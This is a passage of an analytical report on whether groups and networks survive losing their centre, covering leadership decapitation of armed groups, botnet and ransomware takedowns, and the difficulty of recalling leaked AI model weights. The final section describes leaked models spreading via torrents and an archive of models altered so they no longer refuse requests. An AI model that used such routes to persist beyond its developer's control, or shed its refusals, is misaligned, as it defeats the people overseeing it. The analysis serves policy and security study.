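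The case shows that even an organisation built around one man can go on fighting after he dies if others already have the authority to act, and that his power can pass to the people with the weapons as well as to his official successor. But it is little evidence of whether Khamenei's death made Iran weaker or more violent, because the same war was destroying other commanders and a great deal of equipment, and we can't observe what would have happened had he survived. The strikes on Amazon don't settle whether he had been restraining Iran, because he might have ordered them himself.

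Iran is also a poor model for most armed groups. A state can write down its rules of succession, announce the new leader on television and keep paying its soldiers. A group in hiding may not be able to do any of these things safely.

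## Which features predict that a group or network survives the loss of its centre?

Some groups in hiding still give members fixed jobs, write down rules and agree on who takes over if the leader dies. In her 2014 article, Jordan gave two reasons why groups survive decapitation: this kind of bureaucracy and support from the people around them. Her later book, *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), added ideology as a third.

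### Rules, supporters and beliefs

Bureaucracy, local support and some ideologies make a group less dependent on its leader. In a bureaucracy, members already know their duties and who gives them orders, so work can continue while a successor settles in. Local supporters supply money, recruits, hiding places and information, and they have no reason to stop because the leader has died. Jordan argues that a separatist or religious movement draws on ideas that many people in its community already hold, so nobody needs the leader to explain them. A Marxist or white supremacist group may have a doctrine that exists only inside the group.

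Hamas had both rules and supporters. It ran schools, social services and religious institutions for Palestinians, and it combined a formal hierarchy at the top with local networks that could operate on their own. In 2004 Israel killed two of its top leaders, Ahmad Yassin and Abdul Aziz al-Rantisi. Two years later Hamas won the Palestinian elections. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death*, Jordan accepts that losing leaders may have made Hamas's attacks less deadly, although the number of attacks grew over time.

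Outsiders rarely see a secret group's rules, so Jordan used age and size as measurable proxies for bureaucracy, reasoning that older and larger groups tend to become more bureaucratic. In her early data, groups active for more than 40 years never collapsed after losing a leader, and groups with more than 500 members rarely did.

Other researchers haven't found the same pattern. Rowlands and Kilberg (2011), in *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership*, studied 249 groups that had each attempted at least ten attacks. On average, a group had a 4.5% chance of ending in any given year. Age made no difference, and each step up in size category raised the chance by 1.2 percentage points. They used the largest size a group ever reached, because yearly figures were hard to find, and they counted groups that ended for any reason. So their result doesn't directly contradict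 Jordan's claim, which is about groups that have lost a leader. But Price tested that claim and found that small groups did no worse than large ones after losing a leader. Either bureaucracy protects groups less than Jordan thinks, or size is a poor measure of bureaucracy.

Local support is even harder to count. Jordan said so in the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2020), and relied partly on case studies for that reason. Help from other armed groups is easier to record. In Price's data, groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end than groups without them. In *The Death and Life of Terrorist Networks*, Potter partly credits affiliates abroad for the recovery of Islamic State, whose predecessor had also recovered from near defeat in 2007–08. However, Blair and colleagues found that allies may leave when the leader dies.

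The evidence on ideology conflicts. Jordan puts religious groups among the hardest to destroy. Price found that religious groups usually outlast nationalist ones, but are almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. He thinks this is because members depend on the leader to interpret the group's religious teaching.

They may both be right about different groups. Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and put together its doctrine from Buddhism, Hinduism, Christianity, Judaism and the prophecies of Nostradamus. Without him, nobody could say what it meant. A Palestinian could want a state without ever having heard of Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin. Survival seems to depend on whether people outside the group also hold its ideas, and "religious" is a rough label for that.

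### Did the survivors learn to survive?

Megan Stewart, who has written a book about how rebels govern, suggested another explanation for the pattern in the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on Jordan's book, which Tankel introduced in *No Silver Bullets*. Nine organisations suffered most of the leadership losses in Jordan's data, and many of them are Islamist or separatist. These nine have had the most practice at replacing leaders, and may have survived because of that practice, regardless of their ideology. Stewart also noted that bureaucracy, welfare services and large size are typical of insurgents who hold territory, so Jordan may mainly have found that insurgents survive the loss of leaders better than small underground cells do.

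Craig Whiteside, a former US Army officer who studies Islamic State, agreed with Jordan's conclusion but not with her numbers. Her source listed five attacks in 2006 by al-Qaida in Iraq, the group that became Islamic State. Whiteside had collected 1,104 of its public statements from that year alone, and more than 90% of the statements in his collection claimed at least one attack. With so many attacks missing, her data can't show whether the group became more or less active after an American air strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006.

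Whiteside thought the same group could have been Jordan's best example. After Zarqawi's death, it required its leader to be a trained preacher with long service in the movement and ties to the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. It avoided charismatic candidates so that members would be loyal to the position rather than the man. When Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died in 2019, the group announced a successor without revealing who he was, and none of its branches abroad renounced their allegiance.

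This is a problem for Price's argument about succession, because Islamic State is violent, secret and built on shared values. His reasoning still explains why many groups never prepare for a change of leader. People who face danger together become close-knit, and research on other kinds of organisation suggests that close-knit ones are the least stable when the leader changes. A leader who fears his deputies may also leave them untrained or even have them killed. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian group, had 170 followers killed in a single night because he suspected them of treason.

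Groups held together by shared values face a different difficulty, because their members have to believe in a successor. After police caught Andreas Baader, a founder of Germany's Red Army Faction, people who may have been better organisers tried to take over but couldn't command the same loyalty. The cocaine trade didn't have this problem after Pablo Escobar's death in 1993. A leaked US customs report from 2010 concluded that removing important cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade.

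Jordan objected that Price never defines charisma, which makes it hard to tell which groups depend on it. Hindsight may also distort all these accounts, because researchers often learn that a leader was irreplaceable only when nobody manages to replace him.

### What does the leader still do?

Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, tried to avoid that problem. He asked what a leader does that nobody else in the group can do as well, and ruled out using what happened after the leader's removal as evidence.

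Freeman suggested two ways a leader can matter to a group. A leader can inspire people, through charisma or new ideas, to take risks they would otherwise leave to someone else. A leader can also direct operations, which includes choosing targets and managing recruitment and money. Both roles usually become less important as a group grows, because books and videos preserve the ideas and deputies take over the decisions.

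| | The leader directs operations | Others direct operations |
|---|---|---|
| The leader inspires members | Aum Shinrikyo under Asahara, 1995 | Shining Path under Guzmán, 1992 |
| Members don't need him for inspiration | Armed Islamic Group in Algeria, 1994 | Al-Qaida under bin Laden, 2011 |

Removing the leader should do the most damage in the top left corner and the least in the bottom right. Freeman calls a leader's importance "necessary, but not sufficient". Killing a leader who does nothing essential won't destroy a group, and killing an essential one may not either.

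Asahara, Aum's leader, did a great deal himself. He picked the subway lines for the sarin attack, ordered the deaths of members who tried to leave, and sold his bathwater to his followers. After his arrest, Aum renounced violence and shrank to a small sect. But police had also locked up the rest of the leadership and, by the end of the year, some 350 members, so we can't tell what arresting Asahara alone would have done.

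Peru's Shining Path is a less clear case. By 1992 regional commanders ran almost all its operations, but members still worshipped their leader, Guzmán. When police caught him, they also seized a computer with information on 23,430 members, and they arrested 3,600 people in the next eighteen months. Guzmán called for peace from prison, and more than 3,000 members surrendered. Those who wanted to keep fighting split off under a successor.

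Freeman attributes much of this to the loss of an inspiring leader, though he also mentions the computer and the peasant militias that were defeating the group in the countryside. Jordan, by contrast, says activity fell significantly only after the successor's arrest in 1999, and she blames the group's loss of popular support. The computer is also a problem for her theory, because police can use the records that help an organisation outlive its leader to find everyone in it.

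The Algerian case fits Freeman's theory least well. He thinks the Armed Islamic Group became most vulnerable under Djamel Zitouni and Antar Zouabri, whose extreme doctrine justified massacres of civilians. But rivals killed Zitouni in July 1996, and the violence peaked the following year. By the time security forces killed Zouabri in 2002, the group had already shrunk. It had 5,000 to 10,000 fighters at its peak and about 2,000 in 1999, after members who objected to the massacres had broken away. These leaders mattered, but much of their effect was to drive members out. Freeman offered his cases only to check that his theory was plausible.

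### How well can outsiders tell?

Freeman's method works only if outsiders know what the leader was doing. He judged that bin Laden had become unimportant to al-Qaida by 2011, and predicted that bin Laden's death would have little effect. According to Jordan, the files that American commandos took from bin Laden's house showed that he was far more involved in operations than people had assumed. Colin Clarke, the roundtable's third reviewer, likewise describes bin Laden as an active leader to the end. But the internal al-Qaida documents that Freeman cites show bin Laden complaining that his affiliates were incompetent, so he may well have sent many orders that few people obeyed.

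Freeman and Jordan both expected al-Qaida to survive the loss of bin Laden, but for opposite reasons. Freeman thought that bin Laden no longer did anything essential, while Jordan thought that he did, but that the organisation was strong enough to lose him. Al-Qaida did survive, which is consistent with both explanations.

Rowlands and Kilberg tried to classify the structure of more than 300 groups using four types: loose movements without formal leaders, such as the Earth Liberation Front; groups in which everyone is in touch with everyone else; hub-and-spoke groups, in which a central leadership relies on local commanders; and bureaucracies, such as the Palestine Liberation Organization. Hub-and-spoke groups seemed to end about as often as bureaucracies. Rowlands and Kilberg counted al-Qaida as hub-and-spoke, but Freeman considered it more of a movement than an organisation, and Jordan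 describes a partly bureaucratic core with largely independent branches. Since specialists disagree about the structure of one of the world's most studied terrorist groups, their labels for obscure ones may be unreliable.

Price thought a group's structure was often impossible to verify, so he instead recorded whether the group had one leader or several. He admitted this was a weak measure, and it made no significant difference.

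Johnston and Jordan also disagree about whether scattering a group makes it safer. Johnston argued that small separate cells struggle to communicate and move around, so they can't mount large or sophisticated attacks. Jordan replied that groups that were already decentralised when they lost a leader withstood the loss better. A group that scatters under attack may get weaker, but she considers it a different kind of organisation from one that was already decentralised. Iran's provincial commands, which had years to prepare, are an example of the already decentralised kind.

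### Networks with hubs

Physicists have studied the same problem without considering leaders or beliefs. They treat a system as a network of nodes (people, computers or web pages) joined by links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, built two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had links placed at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a few became highly connected hubs. Physicists call this second kind scale-free.

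Albert and colleagues removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest route between any two that remained. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of nodes didn't lengthen the routes, because nearly all the lost nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average route length, and the network broke into fragments once about 18% of its nodes had been removed, starting with the best connected. In the network without hubs, it hardly mattered which nodes they removed, and the network broke up once about 28% were gone.

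They also tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a whole network, such as an internet provider's. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not affect the routes. But when they targeted the best-connected nodes, the map began to break up after losing about 3% of its nodes, or fewer than 200.

A group of ten people shows why. In a star, one person in the middle is linked to each of the other nine. In a ring with cross-links, each person is linked to two neighbours and the person opposite. Two people can communicate if any route connects them, however long.

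Pairs among ten people = 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

Pairs among nine people = 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36

| | Star | Ring with cross-links |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 9 | 15 |
| Average steps between two people | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Pairs who can communicate at first | 45 | 45 |
| Pairs left after the worst possible loss of one person | 0 | 36 |
| Pairs left after a random loss, on average | 32.4 | 36 |

When the star loses its centre, none of the nine remaining people can reach each other. A random loss rarely does this damage, because nine times out of ten it removes someone on the edge. When the ring loses any one person, the other nine can all still communicate. Cutting someone off from the ring requires losing all three people linked to them.

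The star needs fewer links and has slightly shorter routes, which gives people a reason to build one. In a secret group, each extra link is also another conversation that the police might overhear. Zech and Gabbay (2016) describe this trade-off between coordination and secrecy, and list as an open question whether militant networks have highly connected hubs at all.

### What the network model leaves out

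The model does not include repair. The nine people left over from the star need only eight new links to form another star, provided they know how to find one another. Rowlands and Kilberg cite the researcher Michael Kenney on Colombia, where American officials boasted that the days of the drug cartels were over, but the trade passed to smaller, more scattered networks. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of this research, acknowledges that robustness almost always depends on how a system behaves over time, but it covers only the pattern of links.

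A network is harder to repair if the attacks continue. Asfandyar Mir, then a researcher at Stanford, said on the Irregular Warfare Podcast that the American drone campaign in Pakistan had damaged al-Qaida and the Pakistani Taliban from 2008 and kept them from recovering for a long time, though not permanently. Much of this effect came from fear. Members avoided travelling and contacting one another, suspected their comrades of spying, and deserted. Some other studies judged the campaign less favourably, but Mir's account suggests why five years of strikes might have different results from a single strike.

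Staying in contact is also different from being able to act. If the person missing from the ring was the only one who could build a bomb, all 36 pairs can still talk, but nobody can build one. Any of the nine people stranded by the loss of the star's centre could still carry out an attack if each had a plan, money and the necessary skills, even though the pair count is zero. Freeman notes that some jihadis acted on behalf of al-Qaida without ever having met a member.

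Some resources come from outside the network, so a diagram of its members doesn't show them. Clarke concluded from his research on insurgencies that cutting supply lines and outside help generally works better than killing leaders.

### Six predictors of survival

| Predictor | Survival is more likely if | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability of the centre | Someone else can do its job, and the others accept the replacement | Well supported, mostly by case studies such as Islamic State, the drug cartels and Aum Shinrikyo |
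| Outside support | Allies, sympathisers or suppliers go on helping after the loss | Well supported for allied groups; local support is harder to measure |
| Spread of skills and resources | Many members have what they need to act without the centre | Disputed, because scattered groups may be harder to destroy but less capable |
| Prior preparation | The members have settled in advance who takes over and how | Disputed: it worked for Islamic State, but Price thinks secret groups have strong reasons to avoid it, and studies using age and size as stand-ins conflict |
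| Speed of repair | Members can find one another and rebuild faster than the attacker can do more damage | Mainly theoretical, with some support from Colombia and Pakistan |
| Dependence on something only the centre supplies | The rest can do without it, or already have their own | Mainly theoretical: Freeman's cases are suggestive, but other causes were at work in each |

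## What happened when the central servers of botnets and criminal services were seized?

Outsiders can rarely tell what an armed group still needs from its leader, but analysts can check what a program needs from its servers. They can take the program apart, see which servers it contacts and watch what it does when none of them responds. Police and companies have also seized many such servers, so there is a record of what happened next.

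A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software (malware) and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected machine, or bot, regularly contacts a control server for instructions, such as to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install another program. This is the star network described earlier, with the server in the middle. If the server disappears, the malware stays on every bot but receives no new instructions. Careful operators therefore run several servers and build a list of spares into the malware.

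### Emotet's nine months away

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and spread through infected email attachments. Its operators later rented out access to the infected machines to other criminals, who installed their own malware, often ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. NetSec.news gives an estimate of 1.6 million infected devices when police acted.

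In late January 2021, investigators from eight countries took control of the Emotet botnet, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) reports that they took over at least 700 servers. The infected computers still took commands from those servers. On April 25, the police used the servers to remove Emotet from the computers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes a few leftover emails in the weeks after the takedown and then nothing new until November 15.

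Emotet came back with the help of TrickBot, a botnet it had once helped to spread. Cisco Talos saw TrickBot's control servers send infected machines a command to download a new version of Emotet, compiled the day before. An analyst quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* pointed out that the takedown had not kept the criminals from getting the builder, the program that produces new copies of the malware. Within a day, the number of active Emotet control servers rose from 8 to 14, according to a count CISO MAG reported.

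TrickBot, which restarted another botnet, had itself recovered from a takedown. In October 2020 a group of companies took down 94% of its core servers, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point found more than 140,000 victims over the following eleven months.

The operation against Emotet nevertheless stopped one of the world's largest botnets almost completely for more than nine months, and the new version started with far fewer machines. In March 2022 the network company Lumen counted about 130,000 bots, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. The uninstall probably helped, because the operators had to infect their victims again.

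### LockBit loses its customers

LockBit was a ransomware service. Its operators wrote the malware and ran the websites, while affiliates broke into companies and used the malware on them. According to Trend Micro's *Auswirkungen der Operation Cronos auf LockBit*, the operators kept 20% of each ransom, and LockBit accounted for 25 to 33% of ransomware attacks in 2023.

On February 19, 2024, LockBit's sites stopped responding. By nine that evening, they displayed a notice that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) controlled them. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* describes how, the next day, police published indictments and news of arrests on the leak site where LockBit had threatened victims with countdown timers, keeping the site's original look. *Updating* (Dissent, 2024) reports Europol's count of 34 servers in eight countries and two arrests.

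The police also got the list of customers. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* reports that the NCA found 187 of them in the affiliate portal, and that after the seizure the portal greeted them by username. Exposing the affiliates may have hurt LockBit more than the loss of the servers. LockBit had a new leak site within a week, but its affiliates had reason to doubt that it could protect them. A year later, Computer Weekly quoted a researcher who had seen them move to other schemes or start working on their own.

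The group announced version 4.0 of its malware in December 2024, but Arete's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware Threat Resurgence* says the company, which handles ransomware cases, never saw an incident involving it in 2025. That spring someone leaked LockBit's own database, including nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses, according to Arete's *LockBit Ransomware Leak 2025 Exposes Internal Data*. Version 5.0 followed in September 2025, and this time the group recovered. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 163 LockBit victims in the first quarter, the fourth most of any group:

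163 ÷ 2,122 victims of all groups ≈ 8%

That is well below its share in 2023, though the earlier figure counts attacks and this one counts victims named on leak sites. The recovery may already be fading. Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* lists 399 victims for version 5.0 by November 16, 2026, but only 15 in the previous 30 days, compared with about 54 a month in the first quarter. These counts rely on the criminals' own claims, and victims who pay quickly may never appear on the leak site.

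Other ransomware groups took LockBit's place. Two years after the seizure, there was no sign of a lasting fall in ransomware overall. The first quarter of 2026 had 2,122 victims, the second-highest first-quarter total on record.

Some LockBit attacks never depended on the group's servers. The builder for version 3.0 leaked in 2022, and anyone who has it can produce working ransomware with their own ransom note. When Check Point looked at about a dozen victims from September 2025, half had been hit with version 3.0, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers*. Those attackers may have had no connection to the LockBit group.

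### Mirai's published code

The Mirai malware took over routers, cameras and other household devices by trying common factory passwords. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working. In September 2016 a Mirai botnet attacked the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, in what people at the time called the largest such attack on record. On September 30 Mirai's author published the source code on HackForums, a hacking forum. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) suggests that Mirai's author feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy.

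Three weeks after Mirai's code came out, a Mirai botnet knocked out Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and with it Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix. Antonakakis and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, found that infections peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, two months after the release, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Part of the fall came from rival operators fighting over the same devices.

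In September 2018 a US court sentenced three men for writing and using the Mirai botnet software. By then other people had been running and modifying the code for two years, each with their own control servers, so arresting its authors or seizing any one server could not stop it. In January 2026, HEAL Security reported 703 Mirai control servers at Chinese hosting companies alone.

### WannaCry's off switch

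WannaCry was ransomware that spread from one computer to the next without anyone opening an attachment. It began on May 12, 2017, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. It quit if it got an answer and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files.

That afternoon a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address and registered it for about $11, without knowing what effect this would have. New infections stopped doing damage almost at once, though nobody had seized a server or arrested anyone. The malware's writers may have meant the check to detect analysts, whose test machines often answer every request, but it also allowed a single registration to stop new infections from doing damage worldwide.

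The switch couldn't restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it didn't protect computers that couldn't reach the address, for example because a company's firewall blocked it. People also altered the program so that it skipped the check. In *WannaCry Aftershock* (2019), the security company Sophos reported 4.3 million attempted infections in one month, more than two years after the outbreak. Nearly all of them came from versions that ignored the switch, but the encrypting part of these versions was damaged, so they spread without locking anyone's files.

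The original attackers were still free and could have released a corrected version within days. But Microsoft had already published a fix for the security hole, and the pause gave organisations a weekend to install it. Even an interruption of a few days can help a great deal if the victims use the time to protect themselves.

### Websites that sell attacks

Famous cases may not be typical, and a single case can't show what would have happened if the police hadn't acted. Researchers have better evidence on booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have acted against booters repeatedly, and researchers can count the attacks every week.

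Booters often make an attack bigger by sending small requests to badly configured servers with the victim's address forged as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Collier and colleagues used data from decoy servers that pose as badly configured ones and record the victims. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then measured how far the actual number fell below that.

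| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man involved in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a Mirai author again, and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

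The researchers looked for unusually large drops in attacks and then for events that matched, which raises the risk of crediting the police with a drop that had another cause. However, the differences between countries support their interpretation. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. The researchers attributed the rise to revenge.

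The FBI operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began growing again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point, and also found only a temporary reduction.

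Four years later the police tried again on a larger scale. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, and they ran the page shown on the seized sites, which let them count visitors. On December 14, 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. In 25 cases the booter came back, typically within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned, typically within two days.

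Attacks fell after the first wave in four separate counts. The last column of the table gives the study's regression coefficients as percentages, converted with the same formula (e^b − 1) as for attacks after drone strikes.

| Source of the count | Attacks per week before | After | Drop | Drop adjusted for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
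| AmpPot, another set of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, a network security company (the type of attack booters favour) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| The booters' own websites | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the drop in attacks at 20 to 40%, lasting six weeks at most. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the researchers accept that the seizures alone may have achieved less than these figures suggest. The second wave of seizures had no clear effect on any of the four counts.

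The booters that returned got 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. New booters had opened, and some customers may have found other tools. Two booters that together reported more than half of all attacks had survived both waves of seizures. This suggests that removing a supplier has little lasting effect while its customers remain. An earlier British campaign focused on the customers instead. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought search advertisements warning young people that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets kept rising.

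Some booters resell attacks that a larger service carries out. When police closed Webstresser, several smaller sites that had apparently relied on it disappeared too. After the 2022 seizures, one customer's software kept sending attack orders for months to an address that no longer worked. The orders had no effect because the service had supplied the machinery for the attacks.

### Dark-web markets

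Illegal online markets recover even faster. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to follow buyers and sellers through 24 unexpected closures. Police shut some of the markets, and the operators of others ran off with their customers' money. Total trade dropped after a closure but recovered within about nine days on average. The most active users were the most likely to move, and they mostly went to the largest market still open. The study measured only Bitcoin payments, so it would miss users who switched to another currency.

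In 2017 the police took advantage of users' habit of moving to another market when one closes. They shut down AlphaBay, then the largest darknet market, and many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa. According to Vu and colleagues, the Dutch police were already monitoring Hansa's server.

### Why some seizures last longer

| Case | Did existing copies or sites stop working? | What made a restart possible | Length of the effect |
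|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes, if they could reach the address | Altered versions, mostly broken | Lasting |
| Emotet, 2021 | Yes | The builder, its users and TrickBot's bots | More than nine months |
| LockBit, 2024 | The service did, but the leaked builder still worked | The malware and many of the people | Much weaker until late 2025 |
| Booters, December 2022 | Yes | Operators, customers and cheap web addresses | Six weeks at most |
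| Mirai, arrests of its authors | No | Public source code | No lasting effect on its spread |

Seizing a server works best when the copies can't function without it, and worst when the code and its users remain. How long the effect lasts also seems to depend on what the criminals have to rebuild. A booter needs a new web address, which takes a few hours. Emotet had to infect a new set of computers, and LockBit had to win back the trust of affiliates who had seen the police inside its portal. Repeated takedowns also give criminals practice. In the second wave of booter seizures, the typical time between registering a new address and reopening fell from eight hours to two.

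Newer operations have had similar results. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) concluded that police actions often had only a temporary impact. In May 2025, Microsoft and police in several countries acted against Lumma, a program that steals passwords. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Lumma still accounted for more than a third of the control servers detected for such programs that year, partly because it had been so active before the operation. Its operators had moved to hosting companies that tolerate criminals. A similar program, Rhadamanthys, declined sharply after a police operation in November 2025, but the report covers only the first few weeks afterward.

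Like Mirai's code and the LockBit builder, leaked model weights work without the original owner's servers. To act against the copies, the authorities have to find them one by one. The nearest precedent is a campaign against Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool.

### Chasing copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a legal product that security staff use to test their defences by simulating a break-in. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals steal older versions and remove the licence protection. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), ransomware linked to these cracked copies had been used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

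Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* describes the hunt that the company began in 2021. Each Cobalt Strike user runs a control server that the hacked computers contact. A Microsoft engineer built a crawler that searched the internet for these servers and connected to each one it found. The investigators then had to separate criminals from paying customers. Every copy of Cobalt Strike that Fortra sells has its own licence number, or watermark, which remains in cracked copies. Microsoft started a list of suspicious watermarks, and when Fortra joined in early 2023, it supplied more than 200 illegitimate ones, linked to 3,500 servers. Together the companies analysed about 50,000 different cracked copies.

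On March 31, 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association of healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They relied partly on copyright law, since the cracked copies were pirated. They seized 153 web addresses and asked hosting companies to shut down more than 1,900 servers. By July, the number of servers with cracked copies detected worldwide each day had fallen 25% from nearly a thousand, and the number in the United States had fallen 50%. Criminals were moving their servers to China and Russia, where hosting companies were slower to respond.

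Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024, when the National Crime Agency led a week of action with the FBI, Europol and police from five other countries against 690 servers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, they had got 593 of the servers (86%) taken down.

In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies of the software "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. The average time between finding a server and shutting it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike and helped run the campaign against these copies, didn't give the starting number or explain how it counted them.

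Recorded Future found a smaller decline. Cobalt Strike's share of the control servers it detected for tools of this kind fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. Part of that fall came from tracking more tools, and detections of Cobalt Strike itself declined only slightly. Fortra's claim could still be true, because most of the decline could have happened before 2025 and Recorded Future counts legitimate users too. But Cobalt Strike's large lead over every competitor would be surprising if cracked copies had nearly disappeared. The campaign probably reduced criminal use, but outsiders can't confirm by how much.

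Criminals also had alternatives. Three rival tools, RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell, became more common in 2025, although Recorded Future can't say how many of their users had given up Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike's source code has also been available for years.

The campaign targeted servers, but a criminal who lost one could still have the cracked program on a laptop and install it elsewhere. Fortra and its partners therefore had to keep searching, and it mattered a great deal how quickly each server was shut down. They could find a copy only while it was running a server that accepted connections from anyone on the open internet.

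## Can leaked copies be traced and kept from running?

Someone with a leaked model can run it without letting strangers connect, unlike the criminals who ran cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Developers have had a few chances to get a leaked model back, starting with Meta in 2023.

### Leaks that reached the public

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved one by one. On March 3 someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link spread quickly, and the weights were soon available through various torrents, according to CyberScoop. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link, posting the request on the company's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

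Torrents are hard to remove because no single server holds the file. BitTorrent software splits the file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on to others. Anyone with the link can get the whole file as long as the people online have all the pieces between them.

On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository with a script for downloading the weights. Other users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. This removed one way to get the weights, but people who had downloaded them in the previous two and a half weeks still had the files, and there is no sign that Meta ever recovered a copy. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it had little reason to keep pursuing the leaked copies.

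The next leak came from the French company Mistral in early 2024. *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, by The Decoder, reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" put the model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. In one benchmark, it beat every other model except GPT-4. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and didn't demand that they remove the file.

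The leaked copy was compressed and had a watermark, a mark that a developer adds so that it can recognise its model later. By giving each customer's copy a different watermark, a developer could identify whose copy had leaked, but the watermark wouldn't delete anything. Other people were already building on the model. Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is the page for a version with 103 billion weights, made by repeating layers of the original 70-billion-weight model. It was still on the site in 2026. The page also links to a version with 120 billion weights and a blend with another model, so a recall would have had to cover these derived versions as well.

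Microsoft was much faster in April 2024, when it deleted its own model, WizardLM 2, a few hours after deliberately publishing it. Its staff had forgotten a required safety test. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had downloaded the model in those hours and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

Some people now copy models in case a developer withdraws them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down", but a torrent stops working when nobody shares the file. LibreAGI, a members-only archive, tries to prevent this by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person still has. According to PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), its public catalogue had 33 entries at the end of November 2026, and 23 of them were models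 that someone had altered so they no longer refuse requests.

Both sites offer models that their developers gave away, and LibreAGI's are small. Its whole catalogue is about 936 gigabytes, less than the one terabyte of the trillion-weight model in the earlier examples. Volunteers would have to do more to share a stolen frontier model, but a few dozen people with spare disks would be enough.

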